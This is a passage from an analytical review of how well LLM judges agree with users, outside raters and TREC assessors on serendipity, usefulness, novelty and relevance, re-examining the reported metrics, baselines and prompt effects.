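$$\text{MAE} = \frac{321 \times 1 + 1022 \times 0 + 586 \times 1 + 208 \times 2 + 13 \times 3}{2150} = \frac{1362}{2150} \approx 0.63$$

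and puts 1,343 of the 2,150 films in the right class, for an accuracy of 62.5%. The best prompt got 1,010 right. Tokutake and colleagues do not report any baseline of this kind, so these figures, like the others below, are calculations from their counts.

| Method that ignores the film | MAE | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Always answer 2 | 0.63 | 62.5% |
| Always answer 3 | 0.88 | 27.3% |
| Always answer 4 | 1.68 | 10.3% |
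| Shuffle the users' labels at random | 0.92 | 47.5% |

Always answering 2 beats both judges with every prompt, on both measures. This comparison is unfair to the judges, because a researcher without survey answers would not know that 2 is the best constant. Without that knowledge, the natural guess is 3, the middle of the scale. GPT-4o-mini with chain of thought is clearly more accurate than always answering 3, but its MAE is nearly the same, 0.85 against 0.88.

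Tokutake and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from the 0.85. They write, in the paper and on their conference poster, that an MAE below 1.0 shows that the judge can, on average, distinguish serendipitous films (above 3) from the rest (below 3). Presumably, they reason that a 2 and a 4 lie two points apart, so an error of less than one point leaves each on the correct side of 3. But two of the constant guesses also have an MAE below 1.0, although they give every film the same score. Only 221 films have a label of 4 or 5, so errors on them have little effect on the MAE. Scoring all of them as a 2 would add only 0.21.

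A judge with a larger error than a constant prediction may still be able to tell films apart, because it could rank them correctly but score them all too high. The error alone therefore cannot show whether a judge can distinguish between films.

### Lower scores or better discrimination

A prompt can reduce a judge's error in two ways. It can make the judge better at identifying which films are more serendipitous, or it can lower the judge's scores overall. Most users gave low answers, so a judge that initially gives 4s will come closer to those answers if it lowers all its scores, even if it gets no better at identifying serendipitous films.

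The second explanation is enough to account for GPT-4o-mini's whole improvement. Imagine a judge that never looks at the film and draws its score from a hat containing only 2s, 3s and 4s. By changing the mix in the hat, one can reproduce the results of all four prompts almost exactly:

| Prompt | 2s, 3s and 4s in the hat | Hat: MAE, accuracy | GPT-4o-mini: MAE, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare request | 20%, 0%, 80% | 1.47, 20.7% | 1.47, 20.8% |
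| Scale described | 32%, 23%, 45% | 1.16, 30.9% | 1.16, 30.7% |
| Least-to-most | 55%, 11%, 34% | 1.02, 40.8% | 1.01, 40.9% |
| Chain of thought | 64%, 20%, 16% | 0.85, 47.1% | 0.85, 47.0% |

A judge with no ability to tell films apart could have produced these results just by giving fewer 4s, so they are not evidence that any of the prompts improved GPT-4o-mini's judgement. GPT-4o-mini did not actually choose its scores at random, and other mixes of scores would fit the results as well. Tokutake and colleagues do not publish how often it gave each score, so readers cannot check the mixes against the real ones.

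The reasoning steps might have helped the judge tell serendipitous films from familiar ones, or made it score every film more cautiously. Suppose a user who has watched nine heist films is offered a tenth. Asked directly for a serendipity score, a judge may give the film a 4 because it suits her taste so well. If the judge first has to write down 5 for relevance and 1 for unexpectedness, a high score is harder to justify. This would lower the scores of familiar films in particular. The scores for relevance and unexpectedness might show which happened, but Tokutake and colleagues do not report them.

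The simplest way to separate the two effects is to correlate the judge's scores with the users' labels, because subtracting a point from every score leaves the correlation unchanged. Spearman's rank correlation, which uses only the order of the scores, is a good choice for a five-point scale. Another option is to pair films labelled 4 or 5 with films labelled 1 or 2 and calculate how often the judge scores the higher-labelled film higher, counting ties as half, where a judge whose scores were unrelated to the labels would be expected to get 50%.

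One can also split the error itself. If the errors are squared before averaging, the result breaks down exactly into three parts:

$$\text{MSE} = (\bar{j} - \bar{h})^2 + (s_j - s_h)^2 + 2\,s_j s_h (1 - r)$$

Here $\bar{j}$ and $\bar{h}$ are the average scores of the judge and the users, $s_j$ and $s_h$ are the standard deviations of the two sets of scores, and $r$ is the correlation between them. The first part is the error from being too generous or too strict overall, and the second is the error from spreading the scores too widely or too narrowly. Only the third depends on whether the judge gives its higher scores to the films that users scored higher. For the imaginary judge with the hat, the mean squared error falls from 2.99 with the bare request to 1.35 with chain of thought. Nearly all of this drop comes from the first part, which falls from 1.60 to 0.03. The third part falls from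 1.39 to 1.31 only because the scores are slightly less spread out, since the correlation is zero throughout.

Tokutake and colleagues could calculate all of this from scores they already have. For now, the closest evidence on the film survey is the weak correlations that Kang and colleagues found using different models, different prompts and a different label.

#### Error and ordering in other studies

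Studies of other tasks have found that error can change with little change in ordering. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), two of OpenAI's open-weight models scored solutions to research-level mathematics problems, using three versions of the judge prompt. The choice of prompt changed the scale of the scores but hardly changed the order of the solutions, with rank correlations between prompts above 0.9. Each score was an average over 64 calls, which removes much of the random variation, so single scores would probably agree less well across prompts.

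In *Quantiles, Not Points*, Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026) kept the prompt fixed and corrected the scores afterwards. They compared 17 methods for converting a judge's scores to the scale that human raters use, and 14 of them improved significantly on the raw scores. The median rank correlation with human ratings was 0.494 both before and after. Many of the methods cannot change this correlation because they never change the order of two scores, but it also stayed the same for methods that can. Because a method can achieve a low MAE by pulling every score towards the average, Subasic and colleagues also compare the full distribution of scores with the human one. This comparison would catch a judge that gives everything a 2, but not one that shuffled the users' own labels, since its distribution would match the human one exactly.

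The judge with the smallest error can also be the worst at ranking answers. In *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) had three models rate answers to questions about images. Microsoft's Phi-4 had the lowest MAE, 1.005, and the lowest correlation with human scores, 0.303. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest MAE, 1.122, and the highest correlation, 0.459. Choosing among these judges by MAE, as Tokutake and colleagues chose among prompts, would have meant picking Phi-4, the worst of the three at telling good answers from bad.

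### Ranking six recommenders without labels

In the second stage, Tokutake and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini with the chain-of-thought prompt to score the top 20 recommendations that six systems made for each user. The three datasets covered films from MovieLens, books from Goodreads and beauty products from Amazon. All three contain star ratings but no user ratings of serendipity.

Two of the systems, BPRMF and SASRec, aim only to predict what users will like. The other four were designed with serendipity in mind:

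- KFN looks for users with tastes unlike yours and recommends what they disliked.
- UAUM adds a term for unexpectedness to a standard method of predicting ratings.
- DESR and PURS are neural networks, and the formulas of the same names that Kang and colleagues tested come from them.

The table shows the share of recommendations that the judge scored 4 or 5, followed by the average score.

| System | Films | Books | Beauty products |
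|---|---|---|---|
| BPRMF | 8.51%, 2.378 | 1.00%, 2.131 | 0.41%, 2.189 |
| SASRec | 5.95%, 2.339 | 1.28%, 2.199 | 0.24%, 2.187 |
| KFN | 3.38%, 2.134 | 1.13%, 2.294 | 0.13%, 2.168 |
| UAUM | 8.25%, 2.334 | 1.41%, 2.156 | 0.39%, 2.155 |
| DESR | 7.90%, 2.346 | 1.01%, 2.270 | 0.15%, 2.172 |
| PURS | 6.50%, 2.387 | 1.33%, 2.228 | 1.06%, 2.224 |

Tokutake and colleagues conclude that no serendipity system always performs best and that ordinary systems sometimes do better. BPRMF, for example, has the highest share of serendipitous films. Even with a perfect judge, this comparison would favour the ordinary systems somewhat, because the researchers tuned all six systems for accuracy.

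The results also depend on whether one uses the average score or the share of 4s and 5s. On books, UAUM has the highest share of 4s and 5s but the second-lowest average. The two measures put only 7 of the 15 pairs of systems in the same order, about as many as expected by chance. They agree on more pairs for films (10) and beauty products (12).

KFN is a useful check because its recommendations seldom match anything users went on to rate highly. On films it comes last on both summaries, as expected if the judge gives lower scores to films that don't suit the user. On books, KFN has the lowest hit rate of the six systems, about 0.04%, but the judge gives it the highest average serendipity score. Perhaps its books were welcome surprises that users never came across. The judge may also have scored them highly for being unfamiliar and given too little weight to whether users would want them.

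The judge could still rank the systems correctly, since errors on single items can average out. For relevance, there is evidence that they do. Penha, Petrov and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM-judges Align with Human Relevance in Cranfield-style Recommender Evaluation?*, ranked film recommenders once with human relevance labels and once with LLM labels, and the two rankings agreed closely (Kendall's tau of 0.87).

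Otero and Parapar (2026), in *User Preference Induction with LLMs for Offline Top-N Recommendation Evaluation*, made a similar comparison of prompts. They gave Meta's Llama 4 Scout a user's past ratings, a written summary of the user's tastes, or both, and had it predict ratings the user had actually given. The MAE was 0.62 with the ratings, 1.11 with the summary and 0.91 with both. But on one standard measure of recommendation quality, the predictions from all three prompts ranked the recommenders much as the real ratings did, with taus of 0.95, 0.93 and 0.96. The prompt with the smallest error did not have the highest tau, and the prompt with nearly twice that error had a tau only 0.02 lower.

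Otero and Parapar then had the judge also label recommended films that the users had never rated. Agreement with the original ranking fell to between 0.77 and 0.82. They argue that this is not necessarily a bad sign, because the original ranking counts every unrated film as a failure. That is reasonable, but without users' opinions of those films, nobody can tell how much of the change corrects the original ranking and how much is the judge's error. Tokutake and colleagues' second stage lacks user opinions for every item it scores. Testing it would require showing users recommendations from several systems, asking how serendipitous they were, and checking whether the judge ranks the systems in the same order as the users do.

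### The argument from similar averages

Instead of such a test, Tokutake and colleagues cite the averages. The judge's average score was between 2.1 and 2.4 across all systems and datasets, and the average label in the film survey was 2.33. They take this as a sign that the judge "effectively reflects the serendipity assessments of real users".

The averages would probably differ even if the judge were perfect. For the survey, GroupLens picked the least popular films among those that users had already watched and liked. The recommendations in the second stage include books and cosmetics that many users would never have wanted. Kotkov and colleagues call their own sample biased, and their estimates vary widely with the choice of films. By their definitions, at most 8.5% of all the films that MovieLens users rate are serendipitous, but up to 69% of the recommendations that users follow could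 be.

The judge's scores also differ greatly from the survey at the top of the scale, which the averages don't show. In the survey, 10.3% of the films had a label of 4 or 5. The judge gave such scores to 3.4% to 8.5% of the recommended films, about 1% of the books and 0.1% to 1.1% of the beauty products. These figures count against the judge if resemblance to the survey is the test, and they concern the items that a measure of serendipity is supposed to find.

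The match is also not independent of the survey. Tokutake and colleagues chose this prompt because its scores were closest to the survey labels, which ruled out prompts whose scores were far too high or too low on average. They had therefore selected a judge that tends to score around the survey's average, so it is unsurprising that its scores then fell around that average. A judge that answers 2 most of the time and occasionally 3 or 4 would produce averages between 2.1 and 2.4 for almost any items.

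## Comparing judges with outside raters on usefulness and novelty

Because surveying users is expensive, many teams check an LLM judge against outside raters instead. These raters mostly work from the same written material as the judge, often with the same instructions, so the judge only has to apply a shared standard the way they do, rather than predict one person's reaction. That should make agreement easier to reach, but users may not share the standard.

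### Shopping recommendations at Amazon

Amazon's developers must decide which of many versions of their recommendation algorithms to test on live customers. Liu, Regulagedda and colleagues (2026), in *SAER*, describe an LLM judge that helps developers choose. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 reads six months of a customer's purchases, her recent searches and clicks, and a list of ten recommended products. It rates the list as a good, partial or poor match. A good match has at least seven relevant products, some variety and no obvious mistakes, such as offering more of something the customer has just bought in bulk. A poor match has fewer than four relevant products or a severe problem.

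Two experienced developers labelled the same 400 lists by the same guidelines. Two algorithms had made the lists, all of beauty and personal care products, for 200 customers. Liu and colleagues measured agreement with a weighted version of Cohen's kappa, which here counts confusing "good" with "poor" as four times as bad as a one-step disagreement. Kappa was 0.38 between the two developers and 0.58 between the judge and the developers' consensus.

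Liu and colleagues conclude that the judge agrees with the developers' consensus more than the developers agree with each other. These comparisons differ in kind because the consensus combines both developers' labels. The consensus is also unusual because it takes the harsher label whenever the developers differ. One developer alone called 61 lists poor, so at least 61 are poor by consensus. The judge called only 32 poor, so it caught at most about half of them.

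The judge also gave the middle label, "partial", to 85% of the lists. A judge that called every list partial would have agreed with one developer 75% of the time and with the other 71% of the time, while the developers agreed with each other 70% of the time. Raw agreement is therefore weak evidence that the judge can tell lists apart. The kappa is better evidence, because always giving the same label would score 0.

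The developers agreed even less when they compared the two algorithms' lists for the same customer. They gave the same verdict on 44.5% of the 200 pairs, with a kappa of 0.13. The consensus counts disagreements as ties, so 116 pairs are ties. Judging from the published figures, both developers called a tie in only about five of those. The judge matched this consensus 49% of the time, while always answering "tie" would have matched it 58% of the time. The 84 pairs where both developers preferred the same list are more informative, and the judge picked that list in 69 of them (82%).

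In one test with a known answer, Liu and colleagues paired each of 100 real recommendation lists with a list made for somebody else and asked which suited the customer better. The judge picked the right list 91 times, and the developers picked it 78 and 73 times. Checking twenty products against six months of purchases is tedious, and people make mistakes. The prompt also affected the judge's accuracy. Given only the purchase history and a bare question about which list was better, the same model picked the right list 74 times, about as often as the developers.

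Liu and colleagues also ran the two algorithms on live customers for four weeks. Customers clicked on 0.619% of the recommendations from the algorithm that the judge and the developers had preferred, and on 0.523% of those from the other. This is encouraging, but a random guess would have had a 50% chance of picking the better algorithm, and Liu and colleagues say that one experiment cannot establish a general relationship.

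### Predicting what another person found useful

LLM judges and outside raters can also be compared on how well they predict a user's own rating. Chen, Vasilevski and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing Human and LLM Ratings of Music-Recommendation Quality with User Context*, paid people to request music and rate the playlists they received. An LLM and a separate group of people then rated the same playlists, sometimes with a description of what the user liked and disliked. The LLM did at least as well as the people overall, and the description helped both. People did as well or better on playlists of four songs, while the LLM did better on playlists of eight, perhaps because it had information about more of the music. Correlations with users' ratings also rose as the pool of raters grew, so the result of such a comparison depends on how many people are in the pool.

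Research on web search offers more detailed evidence because it distinguishes usefulness from relevance. A page is relevant if it matches the topic of the search, and useful if it helps the searcher achieve her goal. Someone trying to fix a dripping tap may open a page that is entirely about taps but contains nothing new to her. An outside rater can see that the page is on topic but has to guess what she already knew.

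*Leveraging LLMs to Evaluate Usefulness of Document* (Wang, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) used data from a laboratory study in which 25 people did search tasks and rated the usefulness of each page they opened on a four-point scale. Outside raters had labelled the same pages for relevance and usefulness. The table shows how well each set of labels matched the searchers' own ratings on 651 test pages.

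| Labels | Correlation | Kappa | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside raters, relevance | 0.32 | 0.11 | 1.02 |
| Outside raters, usefulness | 0.35 | 0.17 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o, usefulness | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.98 |

The judge and the outside raters seem to have done about equally well. Wang and colleagues write that their judge surpasses the raters, but with 651 pages, chance can easily shift a correlation by 0.03, and the judge's average error was larger than the raters'. The judge's input also included how long the searcher had stayed on each page, the order of her clicks, and whether she had searched again afterwards.

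The judge received all the pages a searcher had opened for a query and picked out the very useful ones, then the fairly useful ones among the rest, and so on. It repeated each round five times with the pages in different orders and took the majority vote. With only one vote per round, this method had a correlation of 0.37 with the searchers' labels, compared with 0.27 when GPT-4o scored each page by itself.

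The figure of 0.35 for outside raters also bears on studies such as Amazon's, where nobody asked the customers. If $r_{JR}$ is the judge's correlation with the raters and $r_{RU}$ is the raters' correlation with the users, then the judge's correlation with the users can lie anywhere between these limits:

$$r_{JR}\,r_{RU} \pm \sqrt{(1-r_{JR}^2)(1-r_{RU}^2)}$$

Suppose a judge's scores correlate at 0.8 with the raters' scores, and the raters' scores correlate at 0.35 with users' scores. The judge's correlation with users could then be anywhere from −0.28 to 0.84. It is 0.28 if the judge's scores predict users' scores only through what they share with the raters'.

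#### A higher figure, with more information

*LLM-Driven Usefulness Judgment for Web Search Evaluation* (Dewan, Gautam and colleagues, 2025) reports a correlation of 0.53 for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B on the same laboratory data. The paper concludes that LLMs can judge usefulness "at or beyond the level of observed human agreement", where human agreement is the 0.35 between searchers and outside raters.

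Dewan and colleagues gave their judge a large advantage over the outside raters by including the searcher's own satisfaction scores, for the query and for the whole task, in its prompt. People who say that a search went well have usually found something useful. On a second dataset, removing these scores lowered the same judge's correlation from 0.41 to 0.35. Dewan and colleagues do not report this test for the dataset that produced the correlation of 0.53. That correlation was the highest among twenty combinations of model and method, and the lowest was 0.10. The kappa for the best combination was 0.19, barely above the outside raters' 0.17.

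A judge can also agree fairly well with searchers on usefulness by relying mostly on relevance. On the second dataset, GPT-4o mini's ratings had a correlation of 0.33 with searchers' usefulness labels when its prompt included outside raters' relevance labels but no satisfaction scores or records of behaviour. Adding the scores and records raised the correlation only to 0.35, while Llama's rose from 0.32 to 0.41.

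Pages that are on topic but useless, or off topic but useful, would show whether a judge can distinguish usefulness from relevance. Dewan, Liu and Shah (2025), in *LLM-Driven Usefulness Labeling for IR Evaluation*, divided pages into four groups by high or low relevance and high or low usefulness. They found correlations between −0.13 and 0.19 in the groups where relevance and usefulness diverge, and concluded that LLMs struggle with such pages. But the correlations were about as low in the other two groups. Each group contains only two of the four usefulness scores, which leaves little variation to predict, so even a good judge would show low correlations. A fairer test would check whether the judge scores the useful off-topic pages above the useless on-topic ones.

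### Experts' ratings of novelty

Outside ratings of unexpectedness are harder to find. The closest quality that experts have rated in large numbers is the novelty of research ideas. Novelty differs slightly from unexpectedness, because an idea can be new to the literature without surprising anyone in the field.

Several studies reuse a dataset from Si and colleagues' 2024 comparison of research ideas from people and from an LLM. It contains 98 ideas about language processing, 49 from each source, and several experts scored each idea's novelty from 1 to 10. The experts often disagreed. *Navigating Ideation Space* (2026) calculates that two experts gave the same idea the same score 20% of the time and came within one point of each other 49% of the time. The paper's automatic measure, which needs no LLM at the scoring stage, correlated at 0.37 with the experts' average scores. This correlation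 is a useful baseline for LLM judges, which cost more to run.

Schopf and Färber built a larger benchmark, RINoBench, in *Is this Idea Novel?* (2026). It has 1,381 ideas, each with a list of related work, an expert's novelty score from 1 to 5 and the expert's written reasons. The LLMs' reasons were close to the experts', but their scores were not. The models rarely called an idea highly novel or completely unoriginal. Models that reason before answering did better but had the same difficulty. *Think-Probe-Respond* (2026) tested six newer models on the benchmark, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5, and found that their scores also clustered strongly around the middle of the scale.

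People who use a judge's written explanation to decide whether to trust its score can be misled. The explanation can cite the right earlier papers and describe the overlap as an expert would, even when the judge gives a 3 to an idea that the expert gave a 1.

*Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) compares three models' ratings of research ideas with 25,139 expert ratings made using the same rubric and scale. The models' scores clustered in the upper middle, so they rated almost everything as acceptable, while experts were harsh on weak ideas. Encouraging the models to use extreme scores increased the standard deviation by only 0.33 on a nine-point scale. The models often gave nearly identical scores to two ideas when a scientist clearly preferred one, so the narrow range made them worse judges in this study, though it need not hurt a judge that still ranks ideas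 correctly.

The models also rated ideas written by AI as more novel than those written by people, which may explain why the results of two other studies differed so much. In *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (2026), two experts and several LLM judges compared research questions written by GPT-5.5 with questions based on real papers and decided which were less obvious. The experts agreed with each other on 60% of the 50 comparisons, but agreement between an expert and an LLM was as low as 22%. Both experts gave one of the three possible verdicts most of the time, so chance alone would produce about 49% agreement between them, and their kappa is only about 0.21. Even so, 22% is very low for three options, and the LLM judges consistently gave GPT-5.5's questions high scores for novelty.

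*InsightPro* (2026) reports much better agreement. Three experts scored 72 research ideas without knowing which system had produced them, and the average correlation between experts was 0.57. GPT-6 Astra's correlation with the experts was 0.59, and that of Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller model, was 0.43. These figures are averages over six qualities, only one of which is novelty, but Astra agreed with the experts as well as they agreed with each other on every quality except soundness.

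Astra is a newer and stronger judge, which probably accounts for some of the improvement. The comparison was also easier in one respect, because Astra had generated all 72 ideas, working within six different systems. If Astra overrated them all by the same amount, the correlation would not change, but the same bias could change the winner when a model's question is compared with a human's. The result therefore supports using Astra to choose among its own ideas, but does not settle whether it can compare them fairly with a scientist's.

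### Ranking search systems at TREC

The most extensive comparisons of LLM labels with outside raters concern relevance and come from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), which the US standards agency NIST has run since 1991. Teams run the same queries through their search systems, NIST's assessors label the passages returned, and the labels determine each system's score. Assessors often disagree about single passages, but *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* (Soboroff, 2024) cites Ellen Voorhees's well-known 1998 finding that these disagreements hardly affect the ranking of the systems.

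LLM labels often do well by the same test. Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues (2024), in *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*, compared them with NIST's labels for 77 entries from 19 teams. GPT-4o graded each passage from 0 to 3 using the UMBRELA tool. Over the 27 queries that assessors had labelled without help, the system rankings based on the two sets of labels had a Kendall's tau of 0.89. When the researchers ranked the systems separately for each query, the average tau was only 0.55. Averaging over nine randomly chosen queries raised tau to 0.77.

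The judge was more lenient than the assessors. On average, it labeled 108 passages per query irrelevant, while they labeled 172. Some of its more lenient labels were defensible. For example, one passage described the Roman general Marius in a series of clues without naming him. The judge identified him and gave the passage the top grade, while the assessor labeled it irrelevant. NIST did not have a second person label the same queries, so it is unknown whether the judge differed from the assessor more than another assessor would have.

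Upadhyay and colleagues conclude that LLM labels can replace human ones for scoring whole systems. *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment* (Clarke and Dietz, 2024) disagrees, pointing out that some systems were so bad that any method would rank them low, which inflates tau. Among the 20 best systems, tau fell to 0.51, so about a quarter of the pairs were in the wrong order. *Limitations of Automatic Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (2024) likewise found much lower agreement on older TREC data when the top of the ranking was given more weight.

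This is a serious problem for researchers, who mostly want to know whether a new system beats the best existing ones. But the best systems have similar scores, so any imperfect set of labels, including a second assessor's, would misrank them more often. The lower tau shows that the LLM's labels are risky for this purpose. Without a second set of human labels, we can't tell whether people would do better.

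Results since then have varied with the task and the measure. *Resources for Automated Evaluation of Assistive RAG Systems that Help Readers* (2026) tested a judge on systems that help people assess the trustworthiness of news. The judge's rankings correlated with human rankings at a tau of 0.68 on one task and 0.87 on another. *NormasTCU* (2026), a study of specialised documents in Brazilian Portuguese, found LLM labels good enough for comparing systems by measures that depend on how high the relevant documents appear, but not by measures that only count the relevant documents among the first ten.

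#### Systems built with the judge's model

Soboroff objects, more basically, that scoring a search system by an LLM judge's labels measures how closely two sets of predictions match, because both the system and the judge predict which documents are relevant. If a new system handles a query better than the judge and ranks first a relevant document that the judge labels irrelevant, the ranking counts as a mistake. No system can score better than the judge, so the judge's ability limits what the test can detect. Human labels also impose a limit, but Soboroff accepts that one because the systems are meant to serve people.

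Clarke and Dietz tried a way to cheat suggested by the same reasoning. They entered a system that collected passages from 15 preliminary searches and had GPT-4o choose the best ones. It ranked fifth by UMBRELA's labels and 28th by the assessors' labels.

They then simulated every team using the judge honestly, as a last step to improve its results. They re-sorted each system's passages by UMBRELA's labels and scored the new rankings with the same labels. Among the top 60 systems, tau with the human ranking fell from about 0.84 to 0.63, and among the top five it was −0.40. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 out of 1 by UMBRELA's labels but only 0.68 to 0.72 by the assessors'. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) presents the same simulation, so it is not independent evidence.

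The inflated scores are the most convincing part of this. The fall in tau is harder to interpret, because re-sorting every system by the same labels also makes the systems more alike, so even an impartial judge would find them harder to rank. Re-sorting also raised the systems' scores under the assessors' labels, which gives teams a good reason to do it even if they don't want to cheat.

Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025), in *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, tested whether LLM judges favour search systems that use LLMs. They compared such systems with artificial rankings, made by sorting passages by the human labels and then adding a few deliberate errors. The best artificial rankings scored well above the LLM systems on the assessors' labels, but below them when Google's Gemini models were the judges. They call this a "clear and substantial bias". However, a ranking sorted by human labels scores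 perfectly on those labels even where they are wrong, so any judge that disagrees with the assessors will score it lower, whether or not that judge favours LLMs.

Their results include one system without an LLM, a keyword method called BM25. On the 2019 queries, a system using Gemini scored 0.24 higher than BM25 by both the human labels and those of the judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro. On the 2020 queries, the gap was 0.22 by human labels and 0.21 by the judge's. The judge did not exaggerate the advantage of using an LLM in this comparison, though its scores were so close to the maximum that it had little room to do so. It may have had a narrower bias, since it rated the Gemini system significantly above a similar one built on another Google model, FLAN-UL2, while the human labels showed no significant difference in either year.

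Balog and colleagues also had Gemini rewrite passages by people, and the Gemini judge did not grade the rewritten versions higher. A preference for LLM-written text therefore does not seem to explain any bias towards LLM-based systems.

#### Replies to the objection

Faggioli and colleagues raised the circularity problem early on, in *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (2023), and suggested two ways around it. The judge might be too expensive to use as a search system, or it might have information that the systems lack. They recognized that the first defence is weak, because even an expensive model can re-sort a handful of passages. The second is stronger, and Soboroff accepts a version of it. For example, a judge that has seen human relevance labels for the test queries can compare the systems' results with those labels instead of relying only on its own judgments.

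Another reply is to check the judge against the people it is supposed to represent. Microsoft has used LLM labels for its search engine Bing since late 2022. According to Balog and colleagues, it chose its prompt by comparing the labels with feedback from real searchers, and it keeps checking them against trained assessors. This would reveal whether the judge and the search engine were both drifting away from what users want, though it doesn't remove the ceiling.

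TREC has continued to use both kinds of labels. For its 2025 evaluation, Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*, combined the labels of several models from different companies, which makes it harder for a team to exploit the quirks of any one model. The resulting system rankings again agreed closely with the assessors' rankings overall, but less closely on single queries. Before the grading, GPT-4.1 had also drafted the list of subtopics that a good passage should cover, which people then checked and edited. Both the assessors and the LLM judges, including GPT-4.1, used this list to grade passages, so their agreement partly reflects the shared list.

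### Which agreement figures can be compared

| Task | Reference | Agreement between people | Judge's agreement with reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating shopping lists (Liu and colleagues) | Harsher of two developers' labels | Weighted kappa 0.38 | Weighted kappa 0.58 |
| Choosing between shopping lists (Liu and colleagues) | Two developers, disagreements as ties | Weighted kappa 0.13 | Weighted kappa 0.43 |
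| Usefulness of web pages (Wang and colleagues) | Searcher's own label | Correlation 0.35 | Correlation 0.38 |
| Usefulness of web pages, satisfaction known (Dewan and colleagues) | Searcher's own label | Correlation 0.35 | Correlation 0.53 |
| Six qualities of research ideas (*InsightPro*) | Three experts | Correlation 0.57 | Correlation 0.59 |
| Less obvious research question (*On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*) | Two experts | 60% of verdicts | As low as 22% |
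| Ranking search systems (Upadhyay and colleagues) | NIST assessors | Not measured | Tau 0.89 |

The last column can't be used to rank the judges because kappas, correlations, percentages and taus are on different scales. In addition, the 0.89 measures system-level agreement, while the other rows measure agreement on single items.

Even the two figures in one row may not be comparable. In the Amazon rows, the human figure measures agreement between two individuals, while the judge's figure measures agreement with their merged label. Some novelty studies have a similar mismatch. *Unlocking LLM Creativity in Science through Analogical Reasoning* (2026) acknowledges that it compares its judge with the experts' combined score but compares the experts with each other in pairs. In the first web search row, both figures measure agreement with the searcher, so 0.35 and 0.38 can be compared directly.

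The web search rows are also the closest to the serendipity studies, where the best judge had a correlation of 0.215 with users' own reports. The web search figures are higher, but those judges had data on what people did after opening a page. No such data exists for a film that a new recommender has not yet shown anyone, so the higher figures do not mean that usefulness is easier to judge than serendipity.

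## Experiments on chain of thought and rated examples in the prompt

Tokutake and colleagues' results cannot show whether written reasoning made their judge better at recognising serendipity or only lowered its scores. Experiments on other tasks come closer to answering this because they measure whether a judge ranks items as people do. In these experiments, reasoning before the score helped most when the prompt did not explain what to look for. It made almost no difference when the prompt included detailed criteria, and it made several small models worse at scoring. Rated examples helped on some datasets and hurt on others.

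### How reasoning affects the score

An LLM writes its reply in small pieces called tokens, each of which depends on the prompt and the tokens before it. In direct scoring, the model writes the score first, so the score depends only on the prompt. With a chain of thought, the model writes its reasoning first, so the score also depends on that reasoning.

This can help when a quality has several parts. In the example of the tenth heist film, a high score no longer fits once the judge has written that the film is not unexpected.

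The same mechanism can lock in an early impression. If the judge's first sentence happens to call the film a bold change from the user's usual choices, the next sentences will probably build on that, and a 4 or 5 follows. Another run might have started with the user's low ratings for similar films and ended at 2. If $x$ is the prompt, $r$ a piece of reasoning and $s$ the score, the overall probability of a score is an average over everything the judge might have written:

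$$p(s \mid x) = \sum_r p(r \mid x)\, p(s \mid x, r)$$

A single run picks one $r$ and reveals only $p(s \mid x, r)$. The variance of the scores has two parts, which a single run does not show equally well:

$$\operatorname{Var}(s) = \mathbb{E}_r[\operatorname{Var}(s \mid r)] + \operatorname{Var}_r(\mathbb{E}[s \mid r])$$

The first part is the uncertainty about the score that remains after the judge has written its reasoning. The second is how much the score depends on which reasoning the judge wrote. If half of the runs end in a 4 and half in a 2, each with complete certainty, the first part is 0 and the second is 1. Each reply then looks confident, and the disagreement shows only when the question is repeated.

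### G-Eval and the average of the possible scores

Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *G-EVAL*, combined a kind of chain of thought with a finer way of reading the score. Their method, which they tested mainly on news summaries, has four steps:

1. The researcher describes the task and one criterion, such as coherence on a scale from 1 to 5.
2. The LLM writes its own evaluation steps for that criterion, for instance to identify the article's key points and then check whether the summary presents them in a logical order.
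3. The steps go into the prompt together with an article and a summary, and the prompt ends with a form that asks for "scores ONLY".
4. A program averages the possible scores, weighting each by the probability that the model gives it.

In G-Eval, the judge writes its chain of thought once per criterion, before it sees any summary. These steps work more like instructions than like reasoning about a particular summary, so G-Eval's results provide little evidence on whether a judge should reason before each score.

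Liu and colleagues added the last step because one score, often a 3, tended to dominate, and because the models gave whole numbers even when asked for decimals. Both habits produce many ties. The weighted score is

$$\text{score} = \sum_{i} p(s_i)\, s_i$$

where $p(s_i)$ is the probability of the score $s_i$. Here is how it could work for three invented films:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Most likely score | Average |
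|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film A | 5% | 45% | 10% | 35% | 5% | 2 | 2.90 |
| Film B | 15% | 60% | 20% | 5% | 0% | 2 | 2.15 |
| Film C | 20% | 25% | 50% | 5% | 0% | 3 | 2.40 |

For film A, the average is 0.05 × 1 + 0.45 × 2 + 0.10 × 3 + 0.35 × 4 + 0.05 × 5 = 2.90. Film A ranks first by average, but by most likely score it ties with B, and C beats both. The average includes the 35% chance of a 4, which the most likely score ignores. However, the average does not show that the model gives a 2 or a 4 a much higher probability than a 3. If users would split into those who love film A and those who are indifferent to it, an average near 3 describes neither group.

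On SummEval, a dataset of summaries that people had rated for four qualities, G-Eval with GPT-4 had an average rank correlation of 0.514 with the human ratings. Removing the generated steps lowered the correlation to 0.500, and removing the averaging lowered it to 0.502, so neither part mattered much. The averaging helped the weaker GPT-3.5 more, raising its correlation from 0.346 to 0.401. OpenAI did not reveal GPT-4's probabilities, so Liu and colleagues asked for each score 20 times and used the frequencies instead, which makes the method much more expensive.

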